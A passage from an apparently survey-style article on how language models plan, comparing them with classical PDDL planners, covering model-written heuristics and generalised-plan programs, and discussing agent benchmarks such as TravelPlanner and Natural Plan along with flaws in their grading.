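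| Study | Best model | Share the model solved | Share a planner solved | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goebel and Zips | o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 98% (LAMA, 10 minutes) | Published competition problems |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 57% (LAMA, 30 minutes) | New tasks, many beyond current planners |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 14% (LAMA, 1 minute) | Blocksworld with towers of up to about 1,000 blocks |
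| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-72B | 68% | 100% (by selection) | Blocksworld with at most 8 blocks |

Verdicts on how language models compare with planners follow the planner's score more closely than the model's. The planner LAMA solved 98% of the problems that Goebel and Zips used, so no language model could have beaten it by much. The tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used were hard enough that LAMA failed on 156 of 360, which left room for a model to catch up. Bohnet and colleagues gave LAMA one minute instead of the usual 30, so their comparison favors Gemini.

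Two models in the table scored 68%, but on problems of very different difficulty. Qwen 2.5-72B was tested on problems with plans of at most ten steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set in which some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Even for the same model and domain, results can vary widely with the size of the instances. Gemini 3 Pro solved 78% of the Blocksworld tasks of Corrêa and colleagues but 35% of those of Bohnet and colleagues.

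Output limits and prompts also differ between studies. Debnath and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached a limit 32 times as high. Goebel and Zips asked for a written reason and a confirmation with every action, and the two Gemini models in their test sometimes ran out of output before finishing a plan. Either choice can be reasonable, since a company may want short answers or reasons for each step, but the results then describe how models perform under that restriction.

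New papers also repeat old findings. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues cited PlanBench for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems. That was roughly true of disguised Blocksworld in 2023.

Most published scores for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro measure how well a model translates problems into PDDL, rather than how well it solves them. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on turning English descriptions into PDDL problem files. Both scored close to the maximum on most classical problems but lower on problems with quantities and durations.

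### What remains of the case against planning by language models

Kambhampati and his co-authors argued from the structure of planning as well as from low scores. They divided planning into two parts: knowing which actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering actions so that they don't interfere with each other. Language models are trained on enough text to be good at the first part, and many early reports of them planning things like weddings and recipes tested little else. The second part requires a search through combinations, which Kambhampati and his co-authors argued language models cannot do. An ordinary model takes the same time on each token whether the problem is easy or hard, whereas a search generally takes longer on harder problems. They concluded that the models were retrieving something similar to a plan from memory.

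Valmeekam and colleagues' main evidence came from disguised problems, which replaced ordinary names with strange ones. GPT-4 solved hardly any of them, and it still solved only 10% when given a key that translated the names back. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could plan should have recovered most of its score on the undisguised problems.

The claim that language models fail even at simple planning is out of date. The claim that they retrieve plans rather than reason is much weaker than it was, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 disguised tasks in domains it did not recognise, and reasoning models use more tokens on harder problems. In 2024 the sceptics themselves called o1 an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrievers before it. As of February 2026, however, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still described the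 planning abilities of language models as contested.

It is still unclear how much the best models search. Their strongest domains have a procedure that always works, and in Blocksworld Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table first. The models are weaker in Sokoban, where no such procedure is known. But the planners are not far ahead there, and a memorised routine alone can hardly explain 15 solved tasks with new boxes and mazes.

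The sceptics' argument that language models can't guarantee correct plans has held up best. A model can present a wrong plan as if it were certainly correct. Adding a validator solves part of the problem.

| Answer | Language model alone | Language model with a validator | Optimal planner that finishes its search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This plan works" | No guarantee | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| "No plan exists" | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guaranteed |
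| "No cheaper plan exists" | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guaranteed |

The last column depends on the planner finishing, but on large problems it often runs out of time and gives no answer. A language model that fails may instead give a wrong answer. For a user who only needs a valid plan, a language model with a validator is now a serious alternative to a planner. Valmeekam and colleagues found that running o1 in a loop with a validator raised its scores. An ordinary language model in such a loop had already reached 82% on a subset of PlanBench's Blocksworld instances and 70% in Logistics, at a lower price than o1.

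Another way to get a guarantee is to have the model describe the problem and a planner solve it. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models write the instance file for a Sokoban puzzle, a parser reports errors, and a planner then finds the plan. The plan is guaranteed correct only for the instance file as written, so a wall in the wrong place still leads to a wrong plan. This was also considerably slower than letting the models reason alone.

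Planners keep their clearest advantage in optimal planning. Corrêa and colleagues left it out of their test, along with problems that involve numbers or time, and they know of no method that guarantees optimal plans by generating text alone. The results of Bohnet and colleagues do not change this, because they could tell which plans were shortest only by using a formula that works for their special instances. On an ordinary instance, neither the model nor VAL could have shown that no shorter plan existed. A language model can still help prove that a plan is optimal without writing the plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that these heuristics never overestimate the remaining cost, which A* needs to guarantee an optimal plan.

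## Language models that write planning programs

A language model that writes out a plan has to get every step right, and it starts from nothing on the next instance. It can instead write one program for the whole domain, which an ordinary computer then runs on each instance. For Spanner, the domain with the one-way path, a program like this one is enough:

```
def spanner_plan(path, spanners_at, nuts):
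    plan, carried = [], []
    for here, ahead in zip(path, path[1:]):
        for s in spanners_at[here]:
            plan.append(("pick up", s, here))
            carried.append(s)
        plan.append(("walk", here, ahead))
    for nut, s in zip(nuts, carried):
        plan.append(("tighten", nut, s))
    return plan
```

The same program works for five nuts or five hundred. Researchers call this a generalised plan. For domains with no simple strategy, a model can still write a heuristic and leave the search to a planner.

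### Choosing one heuristic out of 25

The researchers who tested frontier models on writing plans had already tried this second approach. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used the following method for each domain:

1. Write a prompt with the domain file, the smallest and largest training instances, and a working heuristic for each of two other domains, Gripper and Logistics. Add a description of how the planner stores a state and a list of common mistakes.
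2. Send the same prompt 25 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
3. Run all 25 heuristics on 99 training tasks, using greedy best-first search and at most five minutes per task.
4. Keep the heuristic that solves the most tasks, and break ties by speed.
5. Test it on 90 new tasks, with 30 minutes for each.

The test tasks were far larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. A bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot lead to an invalid plan, because the planner only applies legal actions.

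For each block that is not yet on the right support, the heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Blocksworld counts the blocks on top of it, adds one and doubles the result. The estimate is the sum of these values. In the three-block problem from the start, block a has c on top of it and contributes 4, and block b contributes 2. The estimate is therefore 6, the length of the shortest plan. Once the hand has lifted c, the estimate falls to 4, although five actions remain.

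R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks in eight domains, while the Fast Forward planner's heuristic solved 243 in the same Python program. The best of six standard heuristics solved 324 in Fast Downward, which runs much faster because it is written in C++. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

Those comparisons used one plain search algorithm, whereas competition planners combine several methods. Corrêa's online leaderboard adds such planners on the same 720 tasks.

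| Domain (90 tasks each) | GPT-5's heuristics | Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023 | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 79 | 58 | 55 |
| Childsnack | 61 | 45 | 35 |
| Floortile | 12 | 23 | 12 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 40 | 64 | 68 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Spanner | 68 | 64 | 30 |
| Transport | 70 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 450 | 448 | 396 |

GPT-5's heuristics led by two tasks, which amounts to a tie, but they did so in a slow planner built for teaching. The leaderboard has no models from 2026.

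Writing code helped the weaker model, GPT-4.1, much more than it helped GPT-5. In these eight domains, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of tasks when it had to write the plans itself, and its heuristics solved 45%. GPT-5 solved 57% with its own plans and 63% with heuristics. The heuristic approach also used training tasks, 25 attempts and half an hour of search, so its higher scores reflect the whole system and not just the model.

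### Repairing a heuristic until it needs no search

A good enough heuristic makes search unnecessary. The planner can use hill climbing, which always moves to a neighbouring state with a lower heuristic value and never goes back. It fails if it reaches a state with no such neighbour.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one heuristic at a time and checked each on the training tasks. They stopped checking at the first state where hill climbing could get stuck and showed the model that state, its neighbours and the heuristic's estimates for all of them. The model then wrote a new version.

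One of their examples is a swap, in which two blocks each sit on the other's destination. The first heuristic estimated 4 at the start and 5 after lifting either block, so hill climbing could not begin. The final version checks for circles of blocks that are in each other's way and adds 2 when it finds one. Its estimate starts at 6, the true distance, and falls to 5 after the first step.

The researchers tested three methods on 900 tasks in ten domains, with a limit of five minutes per task.

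| Method | Programs written per domain | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired heuristic with hill climbing | 3.4 on average | 623 (average of three runs) |
| Best of 25 heuristics with greedy search | 25 | 573 |
| Fast Forward's heuristic with greedy search | None | 298 |

Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs, and all the other failures were timeouts. The repaired heuristics solved every Miconic task but only 30 of 90 in Sokoban, where the difficulty had probably shifted from the search to calculating the heuristic estimate.

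Language models have also written heuristics for problems outside classical planning. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), these heuristics matched leading planners on many numeric planning problems.

### Programs that solve a whole domain

Work on using language models to write generalised plans began with Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to summarise a domain, describe a strategy for it and turn the strategy into a Python program. They ran the program on training tasks and sent any errors back to the model. The method worked well in five of seven domains.

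Its weak point was the strategy, since a program that correctly implements a wrong strategy is still wrong. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, the model therefore writes the strategy as pseudocode and follows it to produce plans for a few small tasks. The validator VAL checks these plans before the model writes the program. In Logistics, this check caught a strategy that loaded packages onto a plane without first unloading them from the truck. The best model solved 82% of the test tasks on average over 17 domains.

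Chen, Zenn and colleagues compared such programs with planners in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. Their programs choose one action at a time from the legal ones. Three language models each wrote ten programs per domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small tasks.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Written program, no search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 61 |
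| Childsnack | 11 | 35 |
| Ferry | 90 | 68 |
| Floortile | 0 | 11 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 67 |
| Satellite | 90 | 89 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 40 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 90 | 66 |
| Total | 563 | 557 |

In each domain, the programs solved either all of the tasks or almost none. LAMA's scores fall between those extremes because it usually solves the smaller instances and runs out of time on the larger ones. When Chen and colleagues used the training tasks to decide where to add search, the total number of tasks solved rose to 630.

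Some of the programs' plans in Transport were about 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because randomly chosen actions undid earlier ones.

A perfect score on 90 tasks does not prove that a program solves every task. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) produced such proofs automatically using Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They wrote down which instances count as valid. In a valid Spanner instance, for example, the path has no loops and there are at least as many spanners as nuts. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a program and a proof that the program's plan is legal and reaches the goal in every valid instance.

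This worked in 12 of 13 domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, and took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. The model found no proof for Transport, although its program solved all the easy and medium tasks from the 2023 learning track. Stein and colleagues gave the model a strategy for each domain, so the experiment measured programming and proving but not the ability to find a strategy.

### GenePlan and two new domains

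*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) aims for programs that also write short plans. The system keeps ten programs and scores each by its average plan length on a few training tasks, with a large penalty for failures. The system gives GPT-4o some of the better programs, and GPT-4o combines their ideas into new ones. After every ten new programs, the system keeps the best ten of the 20, and it repeats this for ten generations.

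The researchers wrote two new domains that could not be in the training data. In Research, agents read papers, run experiments and write papers of their own. In Trading, they gather resources and exchange them. The table shows average quality scores, with 1 as the maximum.

| Domains | GenePlan | GPT-4o's program without evolution | LAMA, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (new) | 0.71 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
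| Trading (new) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Average of all eight | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

GenePlan's programs solved all 30 test tasks in both new domains, so the method does not require a familiar domain. Its plan quality was lowest in the Research domain, but one domain is not enough evidence to tell whether unfamiliarity was the reason.

Writing a program is a one-time step for each domain that costs $1.82 and takes 11 minutes on average. The program then takes about half a second per task. In Trading, where LAMA needed more than six minutes per task, the program saved time from the second task on. In Hiking, where LAMA needed three seconds, the program would have saved time only after about 355 tasks.

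With all meaningful names removed, GenePlan solved no tasks in any of the eight domains. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, model-written programs still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner without the names. Chen and colleagues used different models, including one trained to reason at length, which may explain the difference.

Murray and colleagues also tried Sokoban. GPT-4o wrote a search algorithm that solved no tasks, while Fast Downward solved most of them.

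### The argument for generating planners

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that planning research is moving from models that write plans to models that build planners. When a model writes a plan, its computation helps solve only that one problem. A generated planner takes little compute to run, and people can test it before they rely on it. Katz is a co-author of two of the studies above, including the one with GPT-4.

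They acknowledge that GPT-5 comes close to LAMA on existing domains, but object that it gets worse when the names change and needs far more computing power. The objection about computing power still holds, but the one about names has since weakened, because new names had only a small effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Katz and colleagues describe three ways to generate a planner, each with limits:

- The model writes parts of a search program, such as a heuristic. Somebody still has to decide how to represent a state, and the method assumes that the program can see everything relevant. In an app, the only way to learn whether a payment is possible may be to ask the app.
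- The model translates a description into PDDL for an ordinary planner. PDDL struggles with a request such as paying "all" of one's friends when their number is unknown. The usual checks also tend to miss errors of meaning, such as a forgotten precondition.
- The model writes a program that acts directly. Such a program can look something up and then act on it, so they consider this approach the closest to realistic tasks. But it does not work on its own in domains that need search.

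They expect combinations to work best, with written programs for routine parts and search for the rest.

### Difficulty when the model can write code

When a model writes plans without code, small errors add up as the plans get longer. A correct program avoids this, though a program with a wrong strategy may fail at any length. So if the domain has a simple strategy and the model is allowed to write code, adding objects hardly makes the test harder.

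A tester has to decide which ability to measure and state it along with the score.

| Ability | What the model gets | What makes the test harder | Suitable domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a method by hand | The rules and the method, no code | More steps | Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld |
| Finding a method | The rules of an unfamiliar domain; code allowed | Rules that interact in less obvious ways | New domains with a simple method that the tester knows |
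| Programming a method | The rules, the method and code | More kinds of action and more special cases | Rovers, Logistics |
| Designing a search | The rules, code and a time limit | Larger instances, tighter resources | Sokoban, Floortile |

In tests of programming, the number of rules is a more promising way to control difficulty than the number of objects, though a rough one. Stein and colleagues' Lean version of Rovers has 120 definitions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 54 minutes to write the program and proof. A domain about stacking items by weight has 47 definitions and took 9 minutes, but Spanner has only 60 and took 49 minutes.

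A test of whether a model can find a method must also avoid giving the method away. The prompt by Silver and colleagues told the model that a simple strategy without search existed. This hint is a reasonable way to get a working program, but it gives the model part of what it should have to find in such a test.

Large instances are still useful for checking whether a program is general. They should also vary in ways other than size, because a program can rely on incidental details of the training examples. R1's heuristic for Spanner assumes that the worker is named Bob, as in the training tasks. If the worker had any other name, the heuristic would rate every state as hopeless.

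Larger problems can become harder again if the test scores plan quality. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so a test that rewards short plans can still get harder as blocks are added.

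## Testing agents that act step by step

An agent is a language model that calls tools and uses each result to decide what to do next. A delivery agent might read an order in plain English, look up where the truck is, load a parcel, find a road closed and try another. Testing an agent means grading a series of actions, some of which it may have undone, rather than one finished answer, as in a puzzle test.

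Much of the competitions' practice carries over. Testers can still generate new instances, check that they have solutions and keep domains secret. But classical planning makes some assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

| Assumption in classical planning | What can happen to an agent | What the tester then needs |
|---|---|---|
| The solver knows every relevant fact | The agent has to look facts up | A reference solution that uses no more information than the agent can get |
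| Every action has one certain outcome | A call fails, or a road is closed | Several runs per task, and a success rate instead of a pass or fail |
| The goal is exact and fixed | A user asks in plain language, leaves things out or changes their mind | A formal goal behind the request |
| The solver hands in one finished plan | The agent can retry, reset or ask for help | A limit on calls, and a rule about which mistakes end the attempt |

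Suppose each action in a 20-step plan fails 10% of the time and changes nothing when it fails. A fixed list of 20 actions succeeds about 12% of the time. An agent that notices failures and repeats the action will almost always finish, after about 22 attempts on average. Replaying a fixed plan is therefore the wrong way to test agents in this setting. The planning competitions cover such problems only in their small probabilistic track.

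### Fifty tasks with a hidden PDDL model

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) uses tasks with full information and certain outcomes, so uncertainty cannot explain an agent's failures. Each of its five domains has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have 2 to 63 steps. The agents receive only English descriptions, while the validator VAL checks every action against a hidden PDDL model.

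In one load-balancing task, two servers handle web traffic. Each has one batch of traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on the first server and the second server switched off, which takes four steps. If an agent tries to switch off the second server straight away, VAL reports that the server's load is 1 and should be 0, and the attempt ends. The researchers chose to end an attempt after any illegal action because such actions could do harm in a real data centre or hospital.

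The models worked in two ways. Offline, the model reads the description and writes a complete plan. Online, it acts through tools, one of which changes the state while the others only look things up. The limit is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. An agent can therefore look up the task in four calls, work out the whole plan as it would offline, and carry it out, so if a model does worse online, the environment is not the cause.

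All four models did worse online than offline. The table shows each model's best result across six offline prompting methods and three online agent designs.

| Model | Solved offline (of 40) | Solved online (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 10 | 5 |

The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. Skipping the checks cannot fully explain these failures, since offline models cannot check the state either. The researchers think a more likely explanation is that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Adding a second model call to review each action did not help. The share of attempts that ended with an illegal action fell only from 67% to 66%, and the share that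 ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15% because each rejected proposal used up a call.

The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts. Thirteen of the 22 offline successes came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. The models called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

The action records show differences between models that the success rate does not capture. With the simplest prompt, 45% of Flash-Lite's offline plans for solvable tasks were legal throughout, but only 25% reached the goal. Nearly all of GPT-4o's legal plans reached the goal.

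The researchers chose models that do not reason at length because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The test also had only 40 solvable tasks, so two offline methods had to differ by at least 25 percentage points to pass the study's statistical test, and no pair did.

### Short plans that were harder than long ones

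The same study adds to the evidence that plan length is a poor measure of difficulty across domains.

| Domain | Steps in the shortest plans | Offline success, all models and prompts | Best single model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 3–8 | 56% | 88% |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 46% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 30% | 63% |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 30% | 100% |
| Hospital | 2–11 | 28% | 50% |

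One combination of model and prompt solved all eight Logistics tasks, including the one with 63 steps, but no combination solved the Hospital task whose shortest plan has six steps. Long Gripper plans repeat a simple pattern. In Hospital, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, some patients need an isolation bed, and each patient can go only to the right ward. If these rules interact, a six-step plan can go wrong in several ways. The rules stay the same within a domain, so plan length may be a better guide to difficulty there than across domains.

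### Planning one step at a time in Blocksworld

In the 50-task study, one illegal action ended the attempt. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent more room for error in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. Their program, PyPDDLEngine, lets a model query the current state, list the legal actions, carry one out, review its past actions, and start over.

One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld instances from past competitions, with 180 seconds for each. In one condition, the model wrote a whole plan. If a validator rejected it, the model tried again from scratch without being told why. In the other, the model used PyPDDLEngine to act step by step. The baselines were two versions of the planner Fast Downward, one that stops at its first plan and one that spends the remaining time looking for shorter plans.

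| Method | Solved (of 102) | Ran out of time | Gave up early | Tokens per solved instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either version | 87 | 15 | 0 | none |
| Haiku, whole plan | 65 | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku, step by step | 68 | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

The step-by-step method solved three more instances than the whole-plan method but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved instance. The whole-plan method solved at least four instances that the step-by-step agent missed after wrongly deciding that they were unsolvable and stopping. Given its lead of three, the step-by-step method must have solved at least seven that the whole-plan method missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

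Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the feedback the agent received. A programming agent can run tests that show what is still broken. PyPDDLEngine reports whether an action was legal and whether the goal has been reached, but not whether the agent is getting closer. The researchers suggest including in each reply an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. This would take little compute, but it could mislead the agent, since in Blocksworld the correct next step sometimes raises a planner's estimate.

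On the 49 instances that every method solved, the model's plans were mostly shorter than those of the planner that kept improving its plans. Göbel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be recalling solutions from its training data. However, a model can also write short Blocksworld plans by following a simple rule, such as leaving correctly placed blocks alone. Testing on new instances and less familiar domains would help distinguish between these explanations.

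The two studies reach different conclusions about whether acting step by step hurts performance. One likely reason is that one study lets the agent reset after a bad move, while the other fails it at its first illegal action. The studies also used different models and domains.

### Checking travel plans

Many agent tests have no formal model of actions. *TravelPlanner* (2024) asks an agent to collect information with tools and write an itinerary. Its 1,225 requests fall into nine groups, which combine three trip lengths with three levels of constraints. According to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the trips last three, five or seven days. The nine groups give coarse control over difficulty.

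Scripts check the finished itinerary against two kinds of constraint. *ATLAS* (2025) describes hard constraints, such as the budget, and commonsense constraints, which the user does not state. The "micro" pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy, and the "macro" rate is the share of plans that satisfy all constraints of one kind. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of both kinds, so it can be far below the micro rate. If plans had to meet 13 independent constraints and met each one 95% of the time, about 51% would pass.

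Papers can also use the same name for different calculations. *ATLAS* defines the final pass rate as a share of the plans the agent delivered, while *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) counts an undelivered plan as a failure. If an agent delivers 80 plans for 100 requests and 60 of those plans pass, it would score 75% under the first definition and 60% under the second.

Scores on the benchmark are now close to the maximum. *TriFlow* (2025), which came out less than two years after the benchmark, describes a system using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that passed 91% of the 180 validation tasks. It passed 97% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, so only the hard ones leave much room to compare better systems. The system also retrieves information and corrects its plan up to eight times, so its score doesn't depend on the model alone. Researchers were still using the benchmark's metrics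 in November 2026.

Researchers can also change the difficulty by changing the environment. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, the agent fills in the itinerary one field at a time, and the environment tracks the spending. After a $474 flight, for example, it shows that $1,226 of the $1,700 budget is left. This gives the agent a progress signal that PyPDDLEngine lacks, but the agent no longer has to add up the costs itself.

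Newer travel tests have adopted some of the competitions' practices. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) includes requests that cannot be met and conversations in which the agent has to find out what the user wants. It stores the results of real tool calls, so every agent gets the same answers. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests planning for trips with several people and relies partly on a language model to grade the plans. A second model reviews the grades, and it gave its top rating to 98.4% of about 15,600 evaluations. This is weak evidence that the grades are right, since two language models may overlook the same mistakes.

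### Natural Plan and its answer key

Google's Natural Plan benchmark has three kinds of task: finding a meeting time, planning a day of visits to friends, and ordering the cities on a trip. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested two recent models on it and described it as already saturated.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
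| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 98.4% |

The trip-planning gap probably has little to do with planning. La Malfa and colleagues read the answers and found that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini count it only for the city of departure. If a traveller wants three days in Vienna and four in Rome on a six-day trip, flying on day three is correct under the key's rule. Under the models' rule, the same trip has only three days in Rome, and no six-day plan works. Some calendar tasks also had several correct answers but only one in the key. A validator with an explicit rule for travel days would have avoided both problems.

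La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to compare the answers with the key. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average and by 12 points on meeting planning. Scores on PlanBench tasks, graded the same way, varied by 6 to 10 points, although VAL could have determined whether each plan was valid.

### Reusing a benchmark set

*Training the Orchestrator* reused this benchmark set a few months later to test HALO, its trained model for choosing which agent should act next. The set has 11 domains from PlanBench, Natural Plan and classical puzzles. The stated total for PlanBench is 2,270 problems, but the listed groups add up to 1,663. HALO was trained on problems from the same 11 domains used for the main results, although a separate experiment left out four of them.

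HALO scored 88.8% on Natural Plan, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5 mini chose the agents. The HALO paper's average scores for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench and Natural Plan match those in the study by La Malfa and colleagues to the decimal. That study used a language model as the judge and a smaller pool of agents, whereas HALO's scores are supposed to come from a validator. If the HALO researchers copied the old figures, the comparison mixes two ways of grading.

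The largest gain is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini's 51.5% is an average of 93.3% on calendar scheduling, 53.3% on meeting planning and 8.0% on trip planning. A system could raise this average by up to 31 points just by adopting the answer key's rule for travel days. Reusing a test makes results easier to compare but also carries over the original test's flaws.

### A delivery test with four separate controls

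A tester who wants to know why an agent fails needs to vary one source of difficulty at a time, as AlgoWorlds does with size and structure. A delivery domain makes this possible. A truck starts at a depot with all its parcels on board. It must deliver each parcel to its customer but need not return to the depot. Driving between towns uses fuel. The agent can read the order list and the map, phone customers, drive, hand over parcels, and declare the job finished or impossible.

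| Control | Settings | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3, **6**, 12 or 24 parcels | Each parcel goes to a different town |
| Tight resources | **2**, 1.5, 1.2 or 1 times the minimum fuel | A program computes the minimum from the shortest route |
| Hidden information | **0**, 2, 4 or 6 missing addresses | A phone call reveals each address and uses no fuel |
| Irreversible actions | **0**, 2, 4 or 6 parcels that the agent cannot take back | The instance file marks which parcels are returnable |

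The settings in bold form the baseline. Irreversibility needs only one extra action in the domain file:

```
(:action take-back
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (delivered ?p ?l) (at-truck ?t ?l)
                     (returnable ?p))
  :effect (and (in-truck ?p ?t) (not (delivered ?p ?l))))
```

If the tester deletes `(returnable p1)` from an instance file, handing over parcel p1 becomes final. The shortest plan stays the same, because a truck with room for every parcel never gains by leaving one in the wrong town, but an agent that hands over p1 in the wrong town can no longer correct the mistake.

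Testing every combination of the four controls would take 256 settings. Changing one control at a time takes 13 settings, or 390 tasks with 30 per setting. A few combinations are also worth testing, especially hidden addresses with final handovers. An agent that guesses an address instead of phoning can correct a wrong guess if the parcel is returnable and it has enough fuel. Otherwise, the guess may make the task impossible to complete.

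Hidden information needs more care if the agent can obtain it only by travelling. Suppose a parcel belongs to a customer in either town A or town B, and the agent learns which only when it reaches one of the towns. The depot is 3 units of fuel from A and 4 from B, and the towns are 2 units apart.

| First stop | Fuel needed if the customer is in A | Fuel needed if the customer is in B |
|---|---|---|
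| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4 |

A planner that knows the address never needs more than 4 units. With 4 units, an agent that does not know the address can only guess, so a good agent would fail as often as a careless one. With 5 units, going to A first always works. The tester should therefore base the fuel supply on the best strategy available to the agent rather than the best plan in hindsight.

The tester can make a task with known addresses unsolvable by supplying one unit of fuel less than the minimum. This version looks almost identical to a solvable task, so the agent has to work out that the fuel is insufficient. Including both versions penalises agents that always try and agents that give up whenever fuel is short.

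Each model should also get the same tasks offline, with all the addresses, and write a complete plan. If a model succeeds offline but fails as an agent, the action record can help show why. A wrong handover with no earlier phone call means the agent guessed. If it made all the calls and then ran out of fuel, it probably chose a bad route.
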